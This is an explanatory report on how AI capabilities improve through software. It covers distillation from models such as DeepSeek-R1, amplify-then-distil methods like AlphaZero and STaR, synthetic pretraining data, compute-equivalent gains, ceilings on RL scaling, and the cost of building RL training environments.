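DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller open models on answers from R1. It also trained one of the same base models, Qwen2.5-32B, by RL alone for more than 10,000 steps, which allows a direct comparison:

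| Test | Qwen2.5-32B, RL alone | Qwen2.5-32B, distilled from R1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0 | 72.6 | 79.8 |
| MATH-500 | 91.6 | 94.3 | 97.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0 | 62.1 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2 | 57.2 | 65.9 |

The distilled model scored higher on every test, by 26 points on AIME. A likely reason is that a small model seldom finds a good way of reasoning by itself, whereas R1's answers demonstrate one. In DeepSeek's early RL experiments, small models wrote longer and longer answers but mostly repeated themselves.

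Reasoning habits also seem to fit into a small model more easily than knowledge does. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9% on AIME, three times GPT-4o's score. But it scored only 33.8% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, against GPT-4o's 49.9%.

None of the distilled models matched R1 on AIME. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but advancing "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

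### What on-policy distillation costs

Zhao and colleagues report a small case from 2026, with Qwen3-1.7B as the student and a model with 4 billion weights as the teacher. Standard on-policy distillation raised the student's average score on four sets of competition mathematics problems from 9.0% to 26.2%. The run took 56.8 hours on one H100 chip, or about $114 at $2 an hour.

A cheaper method raised the average more, to 39.8%, using 5.0 chip-hours (about $10). The student generated all its answers once, before training, and the training program reused them throughout. The teacher scored 47.5%.

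Reusing the student's early answers worked better than generating fresh ones for 14 of the 17 teacher–student pairs that Zhao and colleagues tried, especially when the two models' most likely tokens initially differed. They favour the explanation that a student very unlike its teacher writes longer and stranger answers as training goes on, and the teacher's probabilities are a poor guide to text the teacher would never have produced. With a closely matched pair from Nvidia, both methods raised the student from 67.1% to 74.1%, almost level with the teacher's 74.4%. That pair is closer to the ones companies use when they merge specialist models into one.

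Across the three teacher-student pairs with detailed results, the best student from any method scored only 0.4 points above its teacher. If students barely surpass their teachers, the strongest model needs some other source of training signal to improve much.

### Amplify, then distil

The teacher can be the same model given far more computation. A developer lets the current model search, reason at length or make many attempts, keeps the answers that pass a check, and trains the model to give those answers directly. The improved model then starts the next round.

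Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, set out this cycle for the board game Hex. They trained a neural network to imitate a search program that simulated 10,000 continuations before each move. Without any lookahead, the network won 87 of 162 games against the search program. They then used the network to guide a new search, which beat the original in 97% of games. The original search with twice as many simulations won only 56%.

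The gain in each round of training depends on how much better the model performs with search than without it, and how much of that gap training closes. Suppose a model solves 40% of problems directly and 70% with search. If training closes 80% of the gap, the model reaches 64% without search. If search then raises it only to 74%, closing 80% of the gap again adds just 8 points.

AlphaZero is the most famous success of this approach. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, started with a network that played at random and knew only the rules. For each position, the network produces move probabilities p and a prediction v of the result. A search guided by the network returns better move probabilities, π. Leaving out a small penalty on large weights, training minimises

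(z − v)² − Σ π × log p

where z is the actual result of the game: −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. The first term improves the predictions, and the second moves the network's choices towards those of the search. In chess, AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training. Most of the hardware went into amplification, with 5,000 chips playing games and 64 newer ones training the network.

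The exact score made this much easier for AlphaZero than it is for a language model. The rules of chess determine z without error, however strong the players become, and a program can generate as many new games as its chips allow. AlphaZero plays against itself, so its opponent improves at the same pace. Most of a language model's work has no exact score, and even in mathematics a correct final answer can follow from bad reasoning. DeepSeek tried an AlphaZero-style search while developing R1 but abandoned it as a way to improve the model repeatedly. Text offers far more possible continuations than chess, and the company struggled to train a model that could judge a half-finished answer.

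The Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR, by Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, is an early version of the cycle for language models. It starts with questions whose answers are known and about ten examples of written reasoning. Each round goes as follows:

1. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer to each question.
2. A program keeps the reasoning that led to correct answers.
3. For each question the model got wrong, it sees the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads there. The program removes the hint from the training example.
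4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and use the result in the next round.

Without step 3, the cycle stalls once the model stops solving new questions, because it learns nothing from its failures. GRPO has the same problem. The two methods are closely related, because keeping correct answers and discarding wrong ones amounts to a reward of 1 or 0.

On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR brought a model with 6 billion weights to 72.5%. Fine-tuning the same model to answer directly gave 60.0%, and a fine-tuned model 30 times larger scored 73.0%. The check was weak because each question has five options, so a random guess passes a fifth of the time. The model improved even though some bad reasoning must have entered the training data.

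### Turning a small library into a large one

Search and checking improve a model's reasoning, but they can't supply the contents of a book that wasn't in its training data. Training directly on a few documents works badly, because a model usually learns a fact only after training on it in many different forms.

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) dealt with this by having a model write many documents about each original. In its method, EntiGraph, GPT-4 Turbo first lists the people, places and ideas in a document, then writes about how they relate, two or three at a time. Thirty such items form 435 pairs and 4,060 triplets, so even a short document can yield a lot of varied text.

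The researchers used EntiGraph to turn 265 articles and short books, 1.3 million tokens in all, into 455 million tokens of synthetic text. They continued pretraining Llama 3 8B on the synthetic text, then asked it four-option questions about the originals, which it could not see. Accuracy rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Letting the model look up passages from the originals, without the additional training, raised accuracy to 60.4%, so EntiGraph delivered 80% of the gain from lookup. Combining the additional training with lookup gave 62.6%. Training on the originals alone made the model slightly worse, and training on simple paraphrases helped much less than EntiGraph.

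EntiGraph doesn't create facts. If one chapter connects A with B and another connects B with C, a model trained on the book may learn both links but miss the one between A and C. The synthetic text spells it out. In a simplified form of the mathematical model that Yang and colleagues propose, the share of links known after t pieces of synthetic text is

p + C × (1 − (1 − a)^t)

where p is the share stated in the source, C is the further share that someone could deduce from it, and a sets the speed of learning. However much text the generator writes, the total can't exceed p + C.

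GPT-4 Turbo was much stronger than the student, so the student might have been learning from GPT-4 Turbo's knowledge instead of the books. In the doctoral thesis *Continually Self-Improving AI* (2026), Zitong Yang repeated the experiment with a generator about as capable as the student. Accuracy was lower than with GPT-4 Turbo at every data size, but adding data raised it at the same rate, which suggests that the books supplied most of the knowledge. The GPT-4 Turbo text was also fairly accurate. In a hand-checked sample of 150 sentences, about half expressed opinions or interpretations, and the source supported 94% of the rest.

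### Who pays for the teacher?

Published compute figures for distillation usually cover the student but omit much of the compute used to produce the teacher. *Graph-Conditioned On-Policy Agent Distillation from Off-the-Shelf Teachers* (2026), however, reports both for one experiment. Training the teacher by RL took 1,169 chip-hours and distilling the student took 47, so the teacher accounted for 96% of the total. If ten students shared that teacher, the total per student would fall from about 1,200 chip-hours to about 164.

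The paper's own method uses a ready-made teacher and produces a better student. It takes 281 chip-hours, excluding the compute used to develop the teacher. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (2026) reports 16 to 37 chip-hours per student, excluding the RL that prepared the teachers. In *Rethinking Self-Distillation for Multi-Teacher Capability Merging* (2026), on-policy distillation from several teachers took 15 to 23 times as much compute as fine-tuning on their answers, but the comparison omits the compute used to generate those answers.

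Leaving out the teacher's training compute is reasonable for a company that already has the teacher, but misleading as a measure of progress across the field. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the teacher's training compute. That looks like a more than thirtyfold efficiency gain, but training both models took 103% of the teacher's compute. Epoch AI thinks that better data, including synthetic data and distillation, may account for most of the measured progress in AI software. If so, some of that progress comes from followers benefiting from compute that a leader had already used.

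Followers can benefit from better models' outputs without trying to. DeepSeek says it didn't deliberately put synthetic data into V3-Base's pretraining, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers from OpenAI's models. Nobody knows how much those answers helped. A software feedback loop has to improve the best model, though, and the company that owns that model has no better model to copy.

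### Can the best model teach its successor?

Such a company can still use a slow or better-informed version of its own model as the teacher. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, used one model as both student and teacher. The student receives only a mathematics problem, while the teacher, a copy of the student, also receives the solution and scores the student's attempt token by token. After each round, the improved student becomes the next teacher. The model also learns from shorter rewrites of its answers if they are still correct.

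With Qwen3-8B, this method averaged 66.0% on four competition tests, compared with 30.4% for an earlier method in which the teacher never changes. The two methods also show the teacher the solution in different ways, so the gain can't be attributed to updating the teacher alone. Both ran with Qwen3's long-reasoning mode switched off, and part of the gain may come from recovering habits the model had already learned. The newer method also depends on outside information, namely 14,717 problems with known solutions.

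That dependence is the main reason to doubt that the cycle works at the scale of pretraining. Suppose a company has 100,000 problems with reliable checks and keeps 16 correct answers to each, with 10,000 tokens per answer. That makes 16 billion tokens, about 0.3% of what Ai2 used to pretrain Olmo 3. More answers to the same problems would add text faster than they add anything new to learn. Models that train repeatedly on their own unchecked output can accumulate errors. Long reasoning might therefore give the next model one substantial improvement and much smaller ones after that.

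Zitong Yang's thesis shows that synthetic text can help pretraining even without a stronger teacher. The method finds pairs of related documents, trains a model to write one from the other, and uses that model to produce new documents from the whole collection. Models pretrained on both the original and new documents did better than models that saw only the originals repeatedly. A model with 3 billion weights got 43% of the gain it would have had from 20 times as much original text, and one with 6 billion got 58%. These models are far smaller than those of leading companies, and each required a new pretraining run.

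## How large are these gains when measured against extra pretraining?

Training Qwen2.5-32B on R1's answers raised its AIME score 26 points above what RL alone achieved, and an evolved scaffold added 13 points on DeepSWE. These figures aren't enough to tell which improvement was larger, because a point may be harder to gain on one test than on the other. Compute-equivalent gain provides a common unit, the amount of extra pretraining that would have had the same effect.

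### Converting points into compute

Epoch AI's 2023 survey, by Tom Davidson, Jean-Stanislas Denain, Pablo Villalobos and Guillem Bas, expresses the gain from a technique as a multiple of pretraining compute. If a model pretrained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model without it would need an estimated compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′ / C.

Suppose ten times the pretraining compute buys 10 points on some test, and a technique buys 7. If each tenfold increase adds the same number of points, the gain is

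10^(7/10) ≈ 5

A technique worth 14 points would have a gain of about 25, so doubling the points squares the factor.

In a real case of this kind from the survey, researchers trained two verifiers, which are models that rate solutions to mathematics problems so that the system can submit the best one. The system scored about 8 points higher with the verifier trained on human judgements of every step than with the one trained only on final answers. With the weaker kind of verifier, using a model with about 200 times the pretraining compute raised the score from 52% to 72%. If 200 times the compute adds 20 points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to 200^(8/20), or about 8 times the compute.

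Most of the survey's figures are cruder. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they searched published papers for small models that beat larger ones by using a technique. For example, a 6-billion-weight version of GPT-3 with a verifier beat the 175-billion-weight version without one. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so adding the verifier was equivalent to increasing training compute at least 26-fold.

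### What the first survey found

Across the survey's five categories (tools, prompting, scaffolding, choosing among solutions, and fine-tuning data), Epoch AI's summary puts the gains at 5 to 20 times in its headline and typically 5 to 30 times in its text. These are some of the individual estimates:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of pretraining | Running cost |
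|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer (calculator, search and other tools) | over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | over 9 on several tests | none | 10 times |
| LATS (an agent that searches through possible actions) | over 10 on coding | none | 80 times |
| Verifier choosing among 100 solutions | over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
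| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | about 5 on science, over 67 on harder mathematics | 10% | unchanged |
| Fine-tuning on a stronger model's explanations | about 10 | 2.5%, without the teacher | unchanged |

The gain is measured only in training compute, so the verifier's gain of 26 excludes the 200-fold increase in the compute used for each answer. That increase may be worthwhile for someone who needs one difficult answer. But a company that serves millions of users, or runs its AI researchers on a fixed stock of chips, might prefer a smaller gain that requires no extra compute per answer.

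### The jump to reasoning models

In 2025, Ho and Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute an ordinary model would need to match a reasoning model. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the scores of OpenAI's ordinary models at different levels of pretraining compute, then read off the compute needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, they estimated that GPT-4o would need about 9 times as much pretraining compute to match o1 at its highest setting. Across three tests and several pairs of models from OpenAI and Anthropic, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10.

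That is a large gain, given that Epoch AI thinks the reasoning models took less than 20% more training compute than their predecessors. It was also fairly broad. Only about a tenth of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs showed essentially no improvement. One exception was GeoBench, which tests the ability to identify where a photograph was taken.

The tenfold figure includes the benefit of longer answers, which raises it. The curve also mixes older and newer models, so some of the improvement it attributes to compute came from better pretraining methods. This makes extra compute look more valuable than it was, which lowers the figure. Ho and Berg also had to guess which models shared a base.

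### How fast software improves each year

The main public estimate of post-training's yearly gains, as opposed to one-time jumps, is in a footnote to the May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. The footnote puts the growth of "effective" training compute between 2018 and 2024 at about 35 times a year, the product of 4.2 for more compute, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for post-training. Anthropic calls the post-training figure an "informal estimate" and gives no reasoning for it. The policy also schedules new tests after six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements, because Anthropic had no metric for their effect.

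Other estimates cover more than post-training or measure something different. The usual starting point is a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues of how quickly the pretraining compute needed for a given level of ability falls. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many tests on one scale to compare models that never took the same test. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at the least training compute with which any developer has reached a given score. *The Price of Progress* starts from the prices of open models and removes the effect of cheaper hardware.

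| Estimate | What it covers | Improvement per year |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | 3 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Mostly pretraining | 6 times |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, including post-training | 16 to 60 times |
| *The Price of Progress* | Cost of running models | 3 times |
| Anthropic | Post-training | 3 times |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | All training | 10 times (80% interval 2 to 50) |

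The last row is Ho's best guess after reviewing most of the others, and Ho warns that it might change from day to day. Anthropic's two software factors multiply to 8.4, which is close to Ho's guess, but Ho's interval is so wide that the agreement means little. The interval includes totals of both 2 and 50. If pretraining methods improve by a factor of 2.8 a year, a total of 50 would leave a factor of 18 for post-training, while a total of 2 would leave 0.7, meaning that post-training was getting worse.

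To measure post-training's share properly, researchers would need the compute, score and release date of many models, but companies rarely publish how much compute they use after pretraining. Researchers therefore tend to compare a finished model's score, which includes the benefits of post-training, with a compute figure that mostly reflects pretraining. Many also assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make one of Ho's estimates as much as nine times too high.

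A tenfold efficiency gain every year also sounds implausible over long periods. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so V3 would have to be about a million times more efficient, even though the two designs are not very different. Ho's explanation is that data got better and that some improvements become more valuable as training runs grow. In one experiment, the modern Transformer design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in small runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with 30 times the compute. Developers who kept their runs the same size would miss that increase.

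### When the conversion breaks down

The gain from a single technique can vary widely between tests. Toolformer's gain was over 20 on factual questions but about 1 on translation, even though it had a translation tool. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, had a gain of more than 3,900 on following instructions and no gain on many standard language tests. The 3,900 figure comes from people's preferences between answers, which OpenAI had trained the model to satisfy.

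Some gains are very large mostly because extra pretraining raised scores so little. In the earlier example, a 7-point improvement was worth 5 times the compute because ten times the compute raised the score by 10 points. If ten times the compute had raised it by only 1 point, the same improvement would have been worth 10 million times the compute. The survey's formula gives a gain of 1.2 million times for one combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on MATH, which Davidson and colleagues treat as a sign that their straight-line assumption failed.

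A weak comparison model has a similar effect. The figure of 9 for step-by-step prompting came from Google's PaLM models. The largest of these had trained on too little text for its size, so it scored low for its compute, and smaller models with better prompts could beat it easily. With models trained on a more suitable amount, the gain on several tasks was only about 1.5.

Sometimes no amount of extra pretraining can match a gain. A model without internet access can't book a flight however large it is, so the gain from giving it a browser is infinite or meaningless when measured this way. Davidson and colleagues left several agent scaffolds without an estimate for this reason. They suggest comparing one scaffold with another, which works but doesn't measure the gain against pretraining.

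Developers can also tune a model to do well on popular tests without making it equally useful elsewhere. Researchers who invent a technique have a similar incentive to report the tests where it does best. Ho thinks tuning should make us only slightly more sceptical of fast progress, because models generalise to some extent. I expect the survey's individual figures to need a larger correction, since most of them rest on one paper each.

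Shen, Li and colleagues avoid some of these problems with a controlled experiment in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026). They pretrained small models on human chess games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, and used RL to train them on puzzles. They then compared different ways of dividing a fixed amount of compute between pretraining and RL. For a model with 20 million weights, the best share for RL rose from 5% to 32% as the total compute budget grew. At small budgets, extra pretraining helped more than extra RL, but RL became more useful once the model was well pretrained.

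The answer also depended on the measure of success. RL improved pass@1 throughout, but in the larger models it barely changed pass@16 and sometimes lowered it slightly, so more pretraining was often the better way to raise pass@16. The same RL run can therefore have a large compute-equivalent gain on pass@1 and almost none on pass@16.

### How much depends on overlap

If a calculator improves results on a mathematics test as much as 20 times the pretraining compute would, and a verifier as much as 26 times, using both should be equivalent to less than 520 times the compute, because they would fix some of the same mistakes. Few papers test techniques both separately and in combination, so forecasters have had to guess how much the gains overlap.

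In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to turn the survey's figures into a yearly trend. They did this for SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI risks and wanted to know how much more capable a leaked or openly released model might become. They first adjusted each gain to an imagined average task, then combined the techniques within each of the survey's five categories. Finally, they sorted the five totals from largest to smallest and calculated

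total gain = C₀ × C₁^M × C₂^(M²) × C₃^(M³) × C₄^(M⁴)

The constant M sets the overlap. At M = 0 only the best category counts, and at M = 1 all five multiply in full. The forecasters chose 0.6, largely by intuition, and also tried other values. By October 2023 their category totals stood at 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. Putting these into the formula gives the middle column below, and the last column is the trend the forecasters reported:

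| M | Total gain by October 2023 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 1,200 times | 4 times |
| 0.45 | about 5,700 times | 6 times |
| 0.6 | about 46,000 times | 10 times |
| 0.8 | about 2.4 million times | 40 times |

The rows use the same evidence, but their yearly rates differ by a factor of ten. Multiplying in full would give a total of more than 800 million. The inputs are also unreliable. One category total rises from 30 to 134 when Lifland and colleagues add a technique they assume contributes nothing.

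The gains did not overlap in the one combination that could be checked. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, an agent method called ReAct had a gain of about 4 and LATS had a gain of about 400. Their combined gain was about 1,850, slightly more than the product of the two. But these figures come from extending a line through the scores of just two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, far beyond either score.

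Lifland and colleagues doubt that gains on one base model could continue indefinitely. They argue that no post-training technique would let GPT-2 match GPT-4 at competitive programming, so the possible gain on that task is equivalent to less than a 10,000-fold increase in pretraining compute. By that standard, their own preferred total of 46,000-fold would be too high for such a case. They recommend that researchers test combinations of techniques on a fixed model and track the scores directly, without converting them into compute.

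### How often the gains arrive

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, an improved version in October, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so the releases were about four months apart. In an interview quoted by Interconnects, Dario Amodei said that most of the improvement in the last two releases came from post-training.

OpenAI kept a similar pace. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model. The preview of o1 appeared in September 2024, the full version in December, o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August. Ho and Berg thought o3 might have come from GPT-4.1 instead, so the shared base isn't certain. A new version also doesn't always bring a gain. OpenAI's May and August 2024 versions of GPT-4o both scored about 49% on GPQA Diamond and on the hardest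 grade of MATH.

Aaron Scher estimates that developers spend a little under a year on each base model and a few months on each flagship version, which leaves time for about three versions per base. OpenAI has gone longer between new base models. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, was its first model since GPT-4.5 with a completely new base, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*.

If post-training improves models threefold a year, a new version every four months needs only a 1.44-fold gain. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Amodei says that discoveries across AI training often bring gains of about 1.2 times, sometimes 2 and occasionally 10. Two 1.2-fold gains would be enough for each version if their effects multiplied in full. The tenfold jump to reasoning models equals about two years of progress at the threefold rate, so a steady yearly average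 can come from a single large discovery after a long period of little progress.

These rates also come from years when developers were spending more and more compute on post-training. Lifland and colleagues point out that the gains would have been slower if that compute had stayed fixed, as it would in a software feedback loop.

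## How far can reinforcement learning be pushed on one base model?

Much of the recent improvement from post-training came from multiplying the compute used for reinforcement learning (RL). RL on one base model also needs tasks that the model hasn't mastered and graders that it can't exploit, and developers may run out of either before they run out of chips.

### When RL runs catch up with pretraining

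RL compute grew tenfold from o1 to o3 in about four months, which was possible because RL started small. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the RL behind R1 took about 6 × 10²³ arithmetic operations, while the largest training runs of the time used more than 10²⁶, over 160 times as many. If RL kept growing tenfold every four months, it would close a 160-fold gap in about nine months and a thousandfold gap in a year. After that, RL could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was growing about fourfold a year, so the next tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four.

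Ord estimated that RL needs four tenfold increases in compute to lift a test score from 20% to 80%. If he is right, that growth would take 16 months at the early rate and more than six years at the later one. On a fixed stock of chips, RL compute would stop growing once RL used all the compute available for training. Epoch AI acknowledged that better data and algorithms may have produced most of the early gains, in which case progress could continue after the growth in compute slowed.

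When companies still spent little on RL, an extra dollar improved a model more there than in pretraining. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) uses this to explain why OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5. In a simplified example, a company spends $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on older kinds of post-training. With the new reasoning methods, the same $2 million of post-training gives equal performance on a base model that cost $20 million, so the total falls from $202 million to $22 million.

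OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5. But training runs and experiments cost more on a larger model, good training tasks take time to collect, and Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI instead scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as time allowed. This is an outsider's reconstruction and covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research and training compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have taken more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

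By 2026 at least one company had put more compute into post-training than its base model had taken to pretrain. Cursor made its coding model Composer 1.5 by scaling RL 20-fold on the base model it had used for Composer 1, according to the company's *Introducing Composer 1.5*. Scores on Cursor's internal coding tests kept rising, most of all on hard tasks. In May 2026 Cursor released Composer 2.5, built on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Creeta's *Composer 2.5 hits near-frontier at 60 lower spend* reports that Cursor, in its launch graphic, attributes about 85% of the model's total compute to its own training. That is nearly six times the compute used to make Kimi K2.5, though Cursor's share includes some continued pretraining.

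Cursor's ratio may not be typical, because the company starts from base models that others have released. Cursor then joined SpaceXAI to train a much larger model from scratch, with ten times the total compute, rather than only adding more RL to Kimi K2.5.

Comparisons of this kind also depend on whether they are made in arithmetic or money. RL spends most of its time generating attempts, which keeps chips less busy than pretraining does. Epoch AI assumes in its cost estimates that pretraining achieves 15–35% of a chip's peak speed and RL 5–20%. At the midpoints of those ranges, the same amount of arithmetic costs twice as much in RL.

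Small studies give mixed results on how much of a training budget should go to RL. In chess experiments by Shen and colleagues, the best share for RL rose with the total budget, but the best model size also grew. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), which analyzes a simplified learner mathematically, gives pretraining the largest share throughout, while the best share for RL first rises and then falls. Neither result is close to the scale of a leading company's runs, but both are evidence against putting all additional compute into RL on an unchanged base model.

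### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, measured what happens when RL on one model simply continues. They spent more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion weights, training it on mathematics problems and testing it on 1,000 similar problems that they had held back. The share of attempts that succeeded followed an S-shaped curve:

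R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting success rate, C is the compute spent on RL so far, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

Some changes to the training method raise A, and others only bring the model to the same ceiling sooner. An invented example shows why the difference is easy to miss. Suppose the original method starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 50% and is halfway there after 4,000 chip-hours. One variant halves that time. Another takes twice as long to reach its halfway point but has a ceiling of 60%. With B = 1.5 in all three cases, the formula gives these success rates:

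| Chip-hours | Original method | Faster variant | Variant with a higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 21.7 |
| 4,000 | 35.0 | 42.2 | 30.4 |
| 16,000 | 46.7 | 48.7 | 49.6 |
| 64,000 | 49.5 | 49.8 | 58.3 |

A researcher who stopped at 4,000 hours would pick the faster variant and throw away the better one.

In the real experiments, allowing longer answers worked much like the slow variant. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit on answer length from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model improved more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling. Larger batches of problems had the same effect. A scheduling change that kept chips from sitting idle made training much more efficient but barely changed the ceiling.

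The most striking gain came from calculating the model's last layer more precisely, which raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. RL systems usually generate attempts with one program and update the weights with another, and the two calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. GRPO and related methods depend on the ratio between those probabilities, so rounding errors can look like changes in the model.

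The ceiling moved 9 points because of rounding, so it can hardly be a fundamental limit of the base model. The rounding fix mattered much less in ScaleRL, the team's final recipe, which combines the best choices from all the experiments. Removing any single component of ScaleRL, including this fix, hardly changed the ceiling for the 8-billion-weight model and mostly made training less efficient. Some of the low ceilings in the earlier tests therefore probably came from faults that several different changes could fix.

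Khatri and colleagues also applied ScaleRL to Llama 4 Scout, a much larger base model. Scout's performance ceiling was far higher, and it surpassed the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute.

ScaleRL's longest run took 100,000 chip-hours, and a curve fitted to the first half closely predicted the second. But the run was small compared with a leading company's training. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days, or 86 million to 396 million chip-hours. Even allowing for ScaleRL's newer chips, that is hundreds of times more computation. Forecasting the second half of a run is also much easier than forecasting a run a hundred times longer. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well S-shaped curves and straight lines predicted later stages of training, and found that their reliability varied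 with the mixture of training problems and the subject of the test.

The formula also assumes a fixed set of training problems. In these experiments, more compute meant repeating the same roughly 52,000 problems, so A is the ceiling for one model on one set of tasks. Training on new tasks may produce a different curve.

### What a training task costs

Training on one subject doesn't reliably improve others. Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tests one improved and the other got worse. A company that wants an agent to handle spreadsheets, customer records and large software projects therefore has good reason to train it on all of them, which requires many environments.

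Barber and Denain asked 18 people at environment startups and AI companies what reinforcement learning environments cost, and published the answers with Epoch AI in early 2026. A simple copy of a website, in which an agent can practise clicking and typing, costs about $20,000. A faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost $300,000. One environment of this kind may support hundreds of tasks, each with its own instructions and grader. A task usually costs $200 to $2,000, though in rare cases a very complex software task can cost $20,000. Buyers pay four or five times as much for exclusive use.

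Specialised startups build many of these environments. They now compete with older data suppliers such as Mercor and Surge, which used to sell mainly human-labelled data, and AI companies are doing more of the work themselves. Scale AI, another data supplier, says it now works mostly on RL (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). In July 2026, Bespoke Labs raised $40 million to build environments, from investors including insiders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta (Dina, 2026, *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*).

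Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over a year, according to a September 2025 report that Barber and Denain cite. By comparison, OpenAI's projected spending on research compute for 2026 was about $19 billion. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks. A run that used 1,568 tasks per step, as Xiaomi's did, would use them all in only about 320 steps if it never repeated one.

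A developer also has to keep supplying harder tasks, because tasks become less useful as the model gets better at them. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed on at least 2–3% of attempts at a new task, partly because a task that it never solves may be impossible. One interviewee suggested discarding a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time. The interviewees said that finding experts to write tasks was easier than managing the experts and checking their work.

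Poor tasks waste compute as well as the money spent on them. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) calculated the compute used per task. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each 500,000 tokens long, and the tokens would sell for $15 per million, one run uses $480 of compute on that task. Five runs use $2,400, so saving a few hundred dollars on the task itself makes little sense.

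The estimate comes from three people who run Mechanize, a company that sells environments, and its assumptions favour expensive ones. Using 16 attempts per task, as DeepSeek and Xiaomi did in the runs described earlier, would cut the total to $600. The price customers pay for tokens also includes a profit margin. But $600 is still within the usual price range of a task, so the basic point holds.

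### Tasks that models build

Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year companies would move from mass-produced tasks to ones experts craft by hand. Several developers have since put much of their effort into producing tasks automatically.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model post-trained only with established methods (fine-tuning, RL and on-policy distillation). DeepSeek focused on programs that write tasks, build environments, and filter both for quality and difficulty. The company credits improvements in these tasks and environments with "essentially all of the observed gains". This is DeepSeek's own judgement, and it doesn't separate the effect of RL from that of the other two methods, but it suggests that a lack of good tasks had limited the model more than a lack of better algorithms.

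Cursor turns existing software into new training tasks. An agent deletes a feature from a program while keeping the rest working, and the model in training has to write the feature again. The program's tests check the result. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* reports using 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2. The company created and selected harder tasks during the run because the model had begun to solve most of the existing ones.

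Before a model can practise on a program, somebody has to get the program running, and Cursor gives that job to an earlier model. Jain, Warner and Zhai, in *Bootstrapping Composer with autoinstall*, explain how Composer 1.5 did it for Composer 2:

1. One agent reads the code and proposes ten commands that should work in a correct installation, with a description of what each should print.
2. A second agent receives three of the commands and tries to make them work. It installs missing software and, where necessary, creates substitute files, databases and user accounts.
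3. The system runs the commands and compares the output with the descriptions. After five failed tries, it discards the environment.

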